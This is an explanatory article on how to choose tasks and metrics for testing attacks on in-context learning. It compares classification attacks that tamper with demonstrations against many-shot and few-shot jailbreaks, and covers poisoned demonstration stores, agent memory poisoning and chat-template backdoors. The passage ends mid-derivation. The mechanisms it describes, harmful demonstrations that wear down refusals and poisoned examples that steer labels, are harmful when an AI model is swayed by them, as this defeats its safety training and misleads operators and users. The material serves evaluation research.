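# Choosing classification and jailbreak tasks to test attacks on in-context learning

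## In-context learning and the two kinds of test

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a developer can sort customer reviews without training a program for the purpose, by showing a general-purpose model a few correctly labeled reviews followed by a new one. An attacker who can alter the examples may therefore be able to alter the model's answers.

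Researchers measure that danger with two kinds of test. An attack succeeds in a classification test when the model gives a wrong label, and in a jailbreak test when the model answers a request that its safety training should make it refuse. Evaluators can run either or both, but the two success rates measure different things.

### How a prompt teaches a task

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave in-context learning its standard form and presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The usual way to adapt a language model at the time was fine-tuning, which updates the weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. They compared prompts with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and as many as would fit (few-shot).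 Few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" without taking a position on whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training.

A small prompt for judging film reviews might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Symbol | Text |
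|---|---|---|
| Instruction | $I$ | Say whether each film review is positive or negative. |
| First demonstration | $(x_1, y_1)$ | "Warm, quick and very funny." Positive |
| Second demonstration | $(x_2, y_2)$ | "I left before the end." Negative |
| Query | $x$ | "The plot never gets going." |

A demonstration, or shot, is a worked example with an input and its label or answer. This prompt has two demonstrations, so it is a 2-shot prompt, and an 8-shot prompt has eight. The query is the new input that the model must answer after the demonstrations. Here the answer should be "negative".

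In symbols, the whole prompt is

$$p = [I; C; x], \qquad C = (x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N)$$

where the semicolons mean only that one piece of text follows another. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, use almost the same notation. They add a symbol for the template, the fixed layout that gives every review and label the same form. The query goes into that layout too, with an empty space where the label belongs, and the model's job is to fill the space. Other writers draw the lines a little differently: Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, count the instruction as part of $C$. It is better to keep the two apart when the subject is attacks, since an attacker may be able to reach one and not the other.

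How does the model fill the space? In a classification task the evaluator knows the possible labels in advance. Call that set $Y$. The model gives each label $c$ in $Y$ a score $f$ that depends on everything earlier in the prompt, and the label with the highest score becomes the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in Y} f(c \mid I, C, x)$$

The demonstrations $C$ and the query $x$ are in the same expression, so changing a word in $C$ can change every score even when the query stays the same. Harmless changes can affect the scores too. Dong and colleagues note that performance is sensitive to the template and to the choice and order of the examples, so a different answer is not in itself a sign of an attack.

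### Where an attacker can tamper

The prompt has three parts, and an attacker can target any of them. The instruction usually comes from the operator, the person or company that runs the service, and a change to it affects every query that follows. The query usually comes from the user, and a change to it affects only that query. Much of the older work on fooling text classifiers dealt with attacks on the query, where the attacker misspells or swaps words in the text the model has to judge.

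An operator can keep a store of demonstrations and draw on it for each new prompt. For example, *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines each demonstration as a pair selected from a candidate pool. Someone who could write to that pool could change the prompt without editing the instruction or the user's text. The same demonstrations can also precede many different queries, so an attacker who corrupts them doesn't need to know what any user will ask.

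Most of the work discussed below concerns demonstrations. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) puts attacks based on in-context learning in their own category and treats the model's dependence on demonstrations as an attack surface. Two studies from 2023 will come up repeatedly. They have the same target but differ in almost everything else.

In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) change characters and words in the demonstration inputs, limiting how far each altered sentence can differ from the original. The attacker can see the model's scores for possible next tokens but not its internals. The attack succeeds when the model mislabels a query it labeled correctly before the change. They tested the attack on GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B.

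Zhou and colleagues add a few extra tokens to each demonstration. Their attacker publishes the model and has full access to its internals, which is a far stronger position. The attack succeeds if the model outputs a label the attacker chose or, in the jailbreak version, a reply that is not a refusal. The models are again small and open-weight, from the GPT-2, OPT, LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral families. The largest has 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size, and results from such models may not carry over to today's frontier systems.

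An attacker could corrupt either the input or the answer in each demonstration. In their formal descriptions, both studies alter the inputs $x_i$ and leave the answers $y_i$ unchanged. The tampered prompt is $p' = [I; C'; x]$, where $C'$ is the corrupted set of demonstrations and the instruction $I$ and query $x$ stay the same. Checking only the answers in the demonstrations would therefore not reveal the attack.

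### The two task families side by side

A task family is a group of test tasks with the same kind of output and the same definition of attack success. The notation covers both families, but the symbols stand for rather different things in each.

| | Classification | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction $I$ | Names the task and the permitted labels | A general direction to answer questions, or nothing |
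| Demonstration $(x_i, y_i)$ | A text and its label | A request and an answer to it |
| Query $x$ | A new text | A harmful request |
| Output | One label from a short list $Y$ | Free text |
| Right behaviour | The label recorded in the dataset | Refusal |
| The attack succeeds if | The label is wrong | The model gives the harmful answer |

Code can score a classification test by comparing the model's label with the correct one recorded in the dataset. A jailbreak test has no such record. The evaluator knows that the model should refuse, but there are countless ways to word a refusal or an answer, and some answers would be useless to anyone with bad intentions. The test therefore needs a judge to decide how each reply counts. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a person.

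The word "clean" also changes its meaning between the columns. In the sentiment example, the clean demonstrations are real reviews with correct labels, which the attacker then corrupts. In a jailbreak test, the demonstrations are often harmful from the start, since they pair forbidden requests with answers that comply. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) studies a setting in which the harmful dataset is the context $C$, and the attacker strengthens the attack by raising the number of shots $N$. That prompt has no clean version, so the natural comparison is the same harmful request with no demonstrations, or with demonstrations of refusal.

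The attacker can also differ between the two kinds of test. Someone who corrupts the examples in a review classifier acts against the operator and the users who rely on the labels. In the many-shot setting, the attacker talks to the model and works only through the conversation, writing both the demonstrations and the query. Zhou and colleagues keep the publisher as the attacker for both, so in their jailbreak test the person who tampers with the demonstrations may not be the one who writes the query.

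### Targeted and untargeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to force an output chosen in advance, while in an untargeted attack any error is enough. If $y$ is the right label, $\hat{y}$ the model's output and $y_T$ the attacker's choice, a targeted attack succeeds when $\hat{y} = y_T$ and an untargeted attack when $\hat{y} \neq y$. Wang and colleagues run an untargeted attack. Zhou and colleagues run a targeted one, and in their sentiment example they try to make the model answer "positive" whatever the review.

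With only two labels, the difference is easy to miss because any error on a negative review must be "positive". It does affect overall accuracy, however. If half the reviews in a test are negative and an attack forces "positive" every time, the attack has fully succeeded, but overall accuracy is still 50 per cent because "positive" is the correct label for the other half. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy on positive and negative reviews separately, which makes the effect visible.

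With more labels, even the result of a single query can meet one aim but not the other. Suppose a task has 14 topics, including athletes, artists and films. If the model labels an article about a footballer "artist", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but an attack aiming for "film" has failed. Other things being equal, the targeted attack is harder, and we can infer little about the success rate of one kind of attack from that of the other.

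Jailbreaks fit the distinction less neatly. An attacker can demand an exact string of harmful text, which is plainly targeted, or accept any reply that goes along with the request. The second standard is the usual one. It requires a change from refusal towards compliance but leaves the wording open. The attacker's search can also have a different goal from the test. Zhou and colleagues search for changes that make one particular compliant reply likely, but count every reply that is not a refusal as a success.

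### Attack success rate

Papers in both families usually summarise a test with the attack success rate, or ASR. In its loosest sense this is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, so 30 successes in 200 cases make an ASR of 15 per cent. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write down a general form for jailbreaks. With the letters adapted to the notation above, let $p'_1, \ldots, p'_M$ be the attacker's prompts, $f(p'_j)$ the model's reply to each, and $b$ the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants. The judge $J$ gives 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

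$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} J(f(p'_j), b)$$

Attack success rate (ASR) is an average of verdicts, and studies differ in what they include. Wang and colleagues include only queries that the model classified correctly before the attack. Zhou and colleagues count any jailbreak reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, whereas HarmBench requires its judge to find the harmful behaviour itself. An ASR percentage is close to meaningless unless the reader knows which cases the researchers counted and what they accepted as success.

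### The standard datasets

A few datasets supply nearly all the test cases. The five classification sets below test general language understanding and text classification, without an attacker. The last two are request sets, which are lists of harmful requests compiled to test whether a model can be made to comply.

- SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews with the label positive or negative. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks, give it about 67,000 training and 1,800 test sentences.
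- Rotten Tomatoes contains 10,662 short extracts from film reviews, which Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, took from the website of that name. Each extract carries the verdict of the full review, so a sour sentence from a favourable review counts as positive.
- RTE, short for Recognizing Textual Entailment, asks whether one passage follows from another. The version in GLUE has two labels and draws on news and Wikipedia text, with about 2,500 training and 3,000 test pairs.
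- TREC contains questions sorted by type. Li and Roth, in *Experimental Data for Question Classification*, provide the collection, and Hugging Face, which hosts a copy, lists 5,500 training and 500 test questions in 6 broad or 50 narrow classes.
- DBpedia contains titles and abstracts of Wikipedia articles in 14 classes. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it with 560,000 training and 70,000 test items.
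- AdvBench contains 500 harmful strings, which the model must reproduce exactly for an attack to count, and 500 harmful instructions, where a reasonable attempt to comply is enough. It comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).
- HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 that come with an image. Of the text behaviours, 100 concern copyright and another 100 depend on an accompanying passage of context.

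## Why both task families are used, and which claim each can support

Classification tests come from research on fooling text classifiers, and jailbreak tests come from separate research on making safety-trained chat models misbehave. Researchers in the two areas assumed different attackers with different aims, and an evaluator who borrows a test also adopts its assumptions about the attacker.

### Where the two families came from

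Attacks on machine learning began with classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the field back to attempts to get spam past a filter and to make image models misclassify pictures, where success was easy to define.

Research on text followed the same pattern. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gathered 16 published attacks in one software toolkit. Thirteen of them are designed to change the output of a model that classifies text or judges whether one passage follows from another. In the paper's opening example, replacing one word of a film review with a synonym moves a classifier from 99 per cent confidence in "positive" to 100 per cent confidence in "negative".

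The toolkit builds each attack from four parts: a goal, limits on how far the text may change, a set of permitted edits and a search method. Wang and colleagues could therefore adapt it to in-context learning with few changes. They masked the rest of the prompt so the search could edit only the demonstrations. They set a separate similarity limit for each demonstration because a single limit across a long prompt worked less well. Their four test sets (SST-2, RTE, TREC and DBpedia) were all ordinary classification tasks.

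Users had been sharing ways around ChatGPT's restrictions on social media since its release, before researchers studied jailbreaks systematically. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested a range of attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all now long out of date. The paper describes a jailbreak as an attempt to draw out an unsafe capability rather than to cause an error. The harm can come from a model understanding the request perfectly and answering it accurately. The paper's smaller request set held 32 prompts based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers had already judged these requests harmful.

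Researchers began using in-context demonstrations for both classification attacks and jailbreaks in 2023. Wang and colleagues published their attack in May. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), published by a separate group in October, filled the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. In November, Zhou and colleagues published one method that they tested on both task families.

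### The case for classification tests

The main advantage of classification is that it is cheap to score. The correct labels are already known, so code can check thousands of outputs for little more than the cost of running the model. A jailbreak test needs a judge, often another language model, and Rando and colleagues note that such judges make mistakes.

Classification also makes the influence of the demonstrations easy to see. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) ran 8-shot tests on six datasets, mainly with LLaMA-2-7B, a small open-weight model. When they swapped labels in the demonstrations, accuracy on SST-2 fell from about 93 per cent to about 7 per cent. The average attack success rate across the six datasets, defined as the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes, was 89 per cent.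 The queries stayed the same, so the drop came from the demonstrations.

An attacker has no obvious reason to make a model misclassify a film review. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, complained that most research on adversarial text mixed security with other purposes. They wanted security studies to use security tasks and model real attackers' goals. Their collection of security datasets, Advbench, is different from the AdvBench request set used in jailbreak tests. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already asked researchers to state their motives explicitly and proposed rules for attackers based on real security situations.

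Film reviews are still useful test material, even though mislabelling them does little harm. Security is only one reason to run such tests, and Morris and colleagues built their toolkit partly to help developers train more robust models. A sentiment test can show that tampered demonstrations control a model's labels, but not that anyone would bother to tamper with them. To support that second claim, the evaluator needs a task in which someone benefits from a wrong label. In *ICL-Evader*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose tasks for their wide use in earlier research and for the strong incentive someone would have to evade the classifier. They kept sentiment analysis but added toxic comments and illicit advertising.

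### The case for jailbreak tests

Jailbreak tasks don't need the justification that classification tasks do, because the harm is clear if a model gives usable help with a crime. They are also directly relevant to safety training.

Jailbreak tests are also simpler because they can do without limits on what the attacker may change. Classification tests need these limits because the right answer depends on the text. If an attacker rewrites a positive review as a negative one, a model that answers "negative" has not been fooled. In a jailbreak test, a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt contains. But Rando and colleagues point out that unlimited attackers are hard to compare. Some successes are also trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied.

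The main objection to using jailbreak tasks is that the prompt may belong entirely to the attacker. In the attack that Wei and colleagues describe, the user writes the whole prompt, so there are no examples from anyone else to hijack. A successful attack shows that a certain kind of context can overcome safety training, but not that an outsider could take over demonstrations that an operator had written or stored.

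Access can differ even among attackers who write their own prompts. The attacker in *Jailbroken* works through a chat interface and cannot change the system prompt or the message history. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) study what models learn from context and present their demonstrations as earlier turns in the conversation, which that attacker could not fabricate. Citing their results as evidence of an attack would require assuming that the attacker controls the conversation record, as a developer with direct access to the model might. The results would not automatically apply to a person typing into a chat window.

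### Four threat models

A threat model states what the attacker wants, can see and can change. The four below cover most attacks on in-context learning.

| Threat model | Who suffers | What the attacker can change | Task family that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher ships tampered demonstrations | Operators and users who trust the package, and third parties if the model stops refusing | The demonstrations, and possibly everything else in the package | Classification for corrupted labels, jailbreak for lost refusals |
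| Someone poisons a store from which the system retrieves demonstrations | The operator and later users | Some items in the store, but not the instruction or the query | Classification, or another task with a checkable outcome |
| A user writes harmful demonstrations | People whom the harmful answer could hurt | The user's own input, including the demonstrations and the request | Jailbreak |
| An author tries to get a text past moderation | Readers whom the filter protects | Only the text under review, which is the query | Classification with moderation labels |

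The publisher is the most powerful attacker. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the publisher access to the whole deployment process, while users can only submit queries. The attack adds a marker sentence to some of the demonstrations with one particular label and leaves all the labels correct. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) objects that attacks of this type require intervention while the model is running, through the user's input, the system prompt or the demonstrations. This requirement is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but not for a publisher who supplies the demonstrations or a user who writes them.

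One version of the attack by Wang and colleagues reached a 72 per cent success rate on DBpedia queries that were not used to prepare the demonstrations, so a publisher or someone who poisons a store does not necessarily need to know the queries. Not knowing the model may be a bigger obstacle, because when Yu and colleagues tried the same kind of altered demonstrations on RTE, the attack did not transfer from one model to another. A publisher knows which model will receive the examples, but an outsider with access to a store may not.

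A defence against one of these attackers may not work against another. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that combining a safety-oriented chat template, which arranges a conversation into a prompt, with a safety-oriented system prompt increased refusals of malicious requests by an average of 12.5 per cent. The paper warns that this protects against untrusted users but not against someone who tampers with the template. Likewise, a model that passes a test of user-written jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to a dishonest publisher.

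The author whose text is being moderated is the weakest of the four attackers. He et al. do not let this attacker query the target model while preparing the text, because repeatedly probing a real filter would raise suspicion. No one has tampered with the classifier's demonstrations in this setting, so a high success rate is evidence that the classifier is fragile, but not that anyone can hijack them.

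### Poisoned stores and retrieved demonstrations

Yu and colleagues compared demonstrations retrieved for their similarity to the query with randomly chosen ones, under attacks on the query, the demonstrations and the store.

Retrieval lowered the average success rate of attacks that altered the query from 59 to 54 per cent with the best retriever, perhaps because similar examples gave the model useful guidance. It raised the average success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack, which alters the demonstration texts, from 24 per cent to between 28 and 31. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model can rely too heavily on retrieved examples. However, one version of the label swap was slightly less successful on average against retrieval.

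One attack on the store replaced half the examples with unrelated material, which removed only about 5 or 6 per cent of clean accuracy when the system used retrieval. This is weak evidence that stores are safe, because a retriever selects items that resemble the query and will tend to pass over unrelated ones. A competent attacker would write items that look relevant.

The attacker in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) alters some of the examples to lower overall performance, so a fall in classification accuracy directly measures the attack's success. Newer work on agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks, fits less easily into either task family. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) study an agent that saves records of successful tasks and later retrieves them as demonstrations. Their attacker cannot edit the memory directly or see other users'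 queries, and can only supply documents for the agent to read. When they tested MetaGPT's DataInterpreter agent with GPT-4o, a few poisoned records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. The agent may then copy unsafe habits, such as skipping validation, when it works for later users. The evaluator has to define and measure that outcome separately, because it is neither a wrong label nor an answer to a forbidden request.

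A poisoned example can also enter an agent's memory without the model following it. In one set of tests in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), about 99 per cent of the poisoned entries entered the memory, but the attack almost never succeeded when the agent retrieved three memories per query. The success rate rose to 13 per cent with five memories and 27 per cent with ten. The paper attributes this to correct examples, which anchor the model when it retrieves only a few memories, whereas a larger selection is more likely to include a poisoned one. Reporting only the 99 per cent would badly overstate the danger.

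### A particular task or general safety

Wei and colleagues draw a distinction that helps explain why a result in one family is a poor guide to the other. Ordinary demonstrations teach a particular task, such as labelling film reviews, whereas theirs aim to shift the model's safety behaviour across tasks. Their examples all show an assistant answering when it should refuse, and may have nothing to do with the subject of the final request.

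They offer a simple mathematical account of how this could work. Suppose that the model's replies come from a mixture of a harmful distribution $P_H$ and a safe one $P_S$:

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda)P_S$$

Safety training makes $\lambda$, the weight on the harmful part, small. Now assume that each harmful answer in the demonstrations is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_H$ as under $P_S$, and that demonstrations change only the balance between the two parts. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harmful to safe after $k$ harmful demonstrations are then at least

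$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{k\Delta}$$

With the invented values $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 1$, the odds start at 1 to 99, pass 1 to 1 at the fifth demonstration and exceed 200 to 1 at the tenth. If the harmful part were ten times rarer, the attacker would need only two or three more demonstrations. The formula does not include the subject of the requests, so unrelated examples can work in this account. The assumptions are strong, though, and a real model may not divide neatly into a harmful part and a safe one.

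Dai and Patel tested four open-weight models and rejected, for all four, the idea that harmful demonstrations simply teach a model a general rule to comply. If they did, examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests should have the same effect. Dai and Patel mixed the two kinds of example, with 4 to 128 demonstrations in the prompt, and measured compliance on 1,404 harmful queries. With the total number of demonstrations held fixed, compliance depended on the mix of harmful and harmless examples, although in GPT-OSS-20B the difference was small and compliance stayed low throughout.

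They then held the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones. This reduced harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, made no significant difference in OLMo-3.1-32B, and raised it very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. Harmful demonstrations therefore seem to teach models something broader than a single task but narrower than general obedience.

Training affects whether harmless examples make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Dai and Patel found that they did in an earlier version of OLMo, but that the effect vanished after preference optimisation, a later training stage in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. They also found that some models copied the format of the demonstrations while still refusing the request. A model can evidently learn from its examples without giving up its safety behaviour, and a film-review test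 would detect only the learning.

### From the claim to the test

The evaluator should settle the claim first and let it determine the family:

- To claim that an attacker can corrupt the labels an operator relies on, use classification and let the attacker change only the demonstrations or the store.
- To claim that an author can evade an in-context filter, use classification with moderation labels and let the attacker change only the query.
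- To claim that demonstrations can overcome safety training, use harmful requests and a safety-trained model.
- To claim that one way of tampering with demonstrations works across different kinds of task, use both families, with the same model and the same attacker access in each.

Success in both families is evidence that an attack is general. A method that flips sentiment labels might depend on a quirk of choosing between two words, but that explanation becomes less likely if the same method also produces long answers to harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of comparison. An attack that succeeds in both families could still fail on a third kind of task.

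Results from the two families are not on a common scale. If an attack scores 90 per cent on SST-2 and 45 per cent on AdvBench, it would be wrong to conclude that it is twice as dangerous to sentiment classifiers as to safety training, because the first figure is the share of wrong labels and the second is the share of replies that a judge accepted as jailbreaks. The evaluator should report both figures and not average them.

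## Setting up a classification test

An evaluator attacking a classifier has to choose a dataset, a number of classes, the label words, the demonstrations, the number of shots and a limit on how much text the attacker may alter. These choices can change the success rate of the same attack by tens of percentage points. The effect is visible in a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who report accuracy before and after their attack, advICL, in every setting they tried.

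### Dataset and number of classes

The model should do well on the task without an attack. A model that guesses at random among $K$ equally common labels is right $1/K$ of the time, which is 50 per cent for SST-2 and RTE, 17 per cent for TREC's six broad classes and 7 per cent for DBpedia's 14. If one class is more common than the others, always naming that class does better than $1/K$, so the model has to beat that figure instead.

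On a small test set, it is hard to tell skill from luck. The version of RTE that Yu and colleagues used has 277 test pairs. On a set that size, guessing would score from 44 to 56 per cent in 19 tests out of 20. Evaluators also tend to try several prompts and keep the best, which inflates the score further. If ten guessers each answered 100 two-label questions, the best would score about 58 per cent on average. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose this expected best score as the baseline. They applied it to six compressed language models on 16 tasks, and more than 20 per cent of the few-shot results that beat ordinary chance failed to beat the stricter baseline.

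The number of classes also affects what a success rate means. Suppose an attack only erases what the model learned from the demonstrations, leaving it to guess at random. With two labels, half of its previously correct answers would become wrong, but with 14 labels about 93 per cent would. A 90 per cent success rate on DBpedia, which has 14 labels, could therefore come from confusion alone, while the same rate on SST-2, which has two, would mean that the attack had pushed the model towards the wrong label. He et al. used only two-label tasks, partly because these simplify evaluation.

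### Label words and prompt layout

Wang and colleagues compare the model's scores for one token per label. GPT-2 splits "Negative" into two tokens, so they put a space in front of the word to make it one. An evaluator can instead let the model write freely and compare its text with the right label. Any output that isn't one of the labels then counts as an error, so accuracy can fall far below chance even if the model never chooses the opposite label. Evaluators who allow free text should count these outputs separately from wrong labels.

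Models also tend to favour one label whatever the prompt contains. In *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied this label bias in GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B on ten classification datasets. They reworded the instruction or reordered the demonstrations and counted how often the prediction changed. Correcting for the bias roughly doubled the number of changes, so the bias had made the models look less sensitive to the prompt than they were. In an attack test, a model that leans towards "positive" will tend to look robust on positive reviews and fragile on negative ones. It helps to report how often the model gives each label before the attack.

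The layout of the prompt can matter as much as the label words. Wang and colleagues repeated their SST-2 test with a prompt that held only the sentences and their labels. With eight shots, LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy fell from 92 to 76 per cent and the ASR rose from 56 to 87 per cent. Their conclusion that the attack works stably under different layouts is fair if the question is whether it works at all, but the ASR rose by 31 points with no change in the attack or the dataset. Layout made far less difference in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, where Llama2-7B's accuracy after one kind of tampering stayed close to 18 per cent in all three layouts.

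### Demonstrations and shots

Accuracy can depend heavily on which demonstrations are drawn. Yu and colleagues drew theirs three times, and on a set of customer reviews with 16 shots the clean accuracy was 84 per cent, plus or minus 13 points. An evaluator who used one draw could easily mistake a bad set of demonstrations for a successful attack. Wang and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the training data for each query and averaged over five repeats. The clean and tampered runs should start from the same draws, so that only the tampering differs.

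The number of shots limits how many labels the model sees. A 1-shot sentiment prompt contains only a positive or a negative example, and an 8-shot DBpedia prompt must leave out at least six of the 14 topics. Random sampling can also fill a short prompt with examples of one label. The evaluator can balance the labels or sample them at random, but must use the same rule at every shot count. The evaluator also needs separate controls to test whether the model uses the demonstrations at all.

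### How much text the attacker may alter

Tampering with demonstrations leaves the query unchanged, so its correct answer stays the same however much the attacker alters the demonstrations. The limit on alterations is there to keep the tampered examples plausible enough to get past an operator who reads them, and to keep each text consistent with its label. If the attacker could turn a positive review into a negative one and leave the label "positive", the test would measure the effect of mislabelled examples.

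Wang and colleagues required each altered demonstration to score at least 0.8 for similarity in meaning to the original. Human annotators then checked successful attacks on LLaMA-7B for coherence, grammar and fluency, and passed between 88 and 96 per cent of them, depending on the dataset and shot count. On SST-2, using a single limit for the whole prompt instead of one for each demonstration lowered the pass rate from about 89 per cent to about 70.

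The strictness of the limit can decide the result. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined published attacks that alter the text being classified and found that 38 per cent of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits to match human judgements of meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise argues that the success rate alone hides how good the similarity limit is.

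A limit can also be a count or a proportion. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* allows five altered words, characters or added tokens per example. RTE texts are about four times as long as SST-2 sentences, so five words are a much larger share of an SST-2 example. A proportional limit instead gives the attacker more words to change in longer texts. Yu and colleagues capped alterations at 15 per cent when they reran advICL on a newer model. They also protected the longer of RTE's two passages, and the ASR on RTE was only 14 per cent.

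### Four ways to count successes

Let $y_i$ be the correct label for query $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer with clean demonstrations, and $\hat{y}'_i$ its answer with tampered ones. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The usual measure in this literature is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong:

$$A = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}'_i \neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]}$$

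He and colleagues object that this leaves out every query the model got wrong at the start. If the model is poor, the result describes only a small part of the test set. They use the drop in recall instead. Recall $R_c$ is the share of items in class $c$ that the model labels correctly, and $R'_c$ is the same share under attack:

$$D_c = R_c - R'_c$$

For a toxicity filter, this is the extra share of toxic comments that get through. The drop can never be larger than the clean recall, so an attack on a weak classifier will look feeble even if it defeats the classifier completely. He and colleagues therefore also report the drop as a share of clean recall:

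$$r_c = \frac{R_c - R'_c}{R_c}$$

For a targeted attack, the evaluator can report $R'_c$ separately for every class, as Zhou and colleagues do in their sentiment tests.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. An attacker wants a classifier to call every review positive. Before the attack, the model labels 80 of 100 negative reviews correctly. The attack makes 64 of those 80 labels wrong and happens to correct 4 of the other 20, leaving 20 correct. On 100 positive reviews, the number of correct labels rises from 90 to 97.

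| Measure | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Initially correct answers that become wrong (negative reviews) | 64/80 = 80% | The 20 reviews it leaves out, and the 4 answers that the attack corrected |
| Drop in recall on negative reviews | 80 − 20 = 60 points | How much of the classifier's ability was there to lose, and any change on positive reviews |
| Drop divided by clean recall | 60/80 = 75% | The starting level, since a fall from 8% to 2% gives the same figure |
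| Accuracy per class under attack | Negative 20%, positive 97% | Whether the model already favoured "positive" and, with more than two labels, which wrong label it gave |

The first and third measures differ because of the four corrected answers. If $b$ right answers turn wrong and $g$ wrong answers turn right, the first measure counts only $b$, while the third counts $b - g$. He and colleagues therefore warn that their rates can be negative, which happens when an attack improves the classifier. With more than two labels, evaluating a targeted attack also requires counting how often the model gives the attacker's chosen label to queries from other classes. It is safest to publish clean and attacked accuracy for each class and the number of answers that changed in each direction, so that readers can work out any of the four measures.

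### The advICL results

Wang and colleagues used four datasets, three models and three shot counts, and calculated the ASR with the first formula. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and, in brackets, the ASR, all in per cent.

| Model | Dataset | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | SST-2 | 59.4 → 51.0 (14) | 65.6 → 25.2 (62) | 62.6 → 11.2 (82) |
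| | RTE | 56.8 → 20.8 (63) | 56.8 → 4.2 (93) | 57.8 → 1.4 (98) |
| | TREC | 20.0 → 14.8 (25) | 25.2 → 9.6 (61) | 31.4 → 7.4 (76) |
| | DBpedia | 37.6 → 7.2 (81) | 49.4 → 0.6 (99) | 60.4 → 0.4 (99) |
| LLaMA-7B | SST-2 | 69.0 → 40.0 (42) | 81.8 → 45.8 (44) | 92.2 → 40.2 (56) |
| | RTE | 73.4 → 16.4 (78) | 59.0 → 0.2 (100) | 61.8 → 0.0 (100) |
| | TREC | 53.4 → 31.0 (42) | 51.0 → 11.0 (78) | 58.4 → 5.4 (91) |
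| | DBpedia | 71.0 → 28.8 (59) | 78.4 → 6.8 (91) | 77.8 → 1.8 (98) |
| Vicuna-7B | SST-2 | 79.8 → 57.4 (28) | 79.2 → 43.4 (45) | 82.8 → 27.4 (67) |
| | RTE | 73.0 → 30.6 (58) | 69.8 → 5.6 (92) | 68.2 → 0.6 (99) |
| | TREC | 60.0 → 40.4 (33) | 47.6 → 10.0 (79) | 38.6 → 8.0 (79) |
| | DBpedia | 77.2 → 40.0 (48) | 52.6 → 6.2 (88) | 41.4 → 1.6 (96) |

A reader can recover the success rates by dividing the accuracy lost by the original accuracy. For LLaMA-7B with eight shots, the attack removes 52.0 of 92.2 accuracy points on SST-2 (56 per cent), 76.0 of 77.8 on DBpedia (98 per cent), and all 61.8 on RTE (100 per cent). This calculation works because the attacker tampers separately for each query and gains nothing by correcting a wrong answer, so $g$ is zero or close to it.

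These results show that small changes to the demonstrations can control a small model's answers.

### Why the highest rate is weak evidence

On RTE, LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy with eight shots is only 61.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Imagine that the model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the queries and guesses the rest. Its accuracy $a$ with $K$ labels is then

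$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{K}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{Ka - 1}{K - 1}$$

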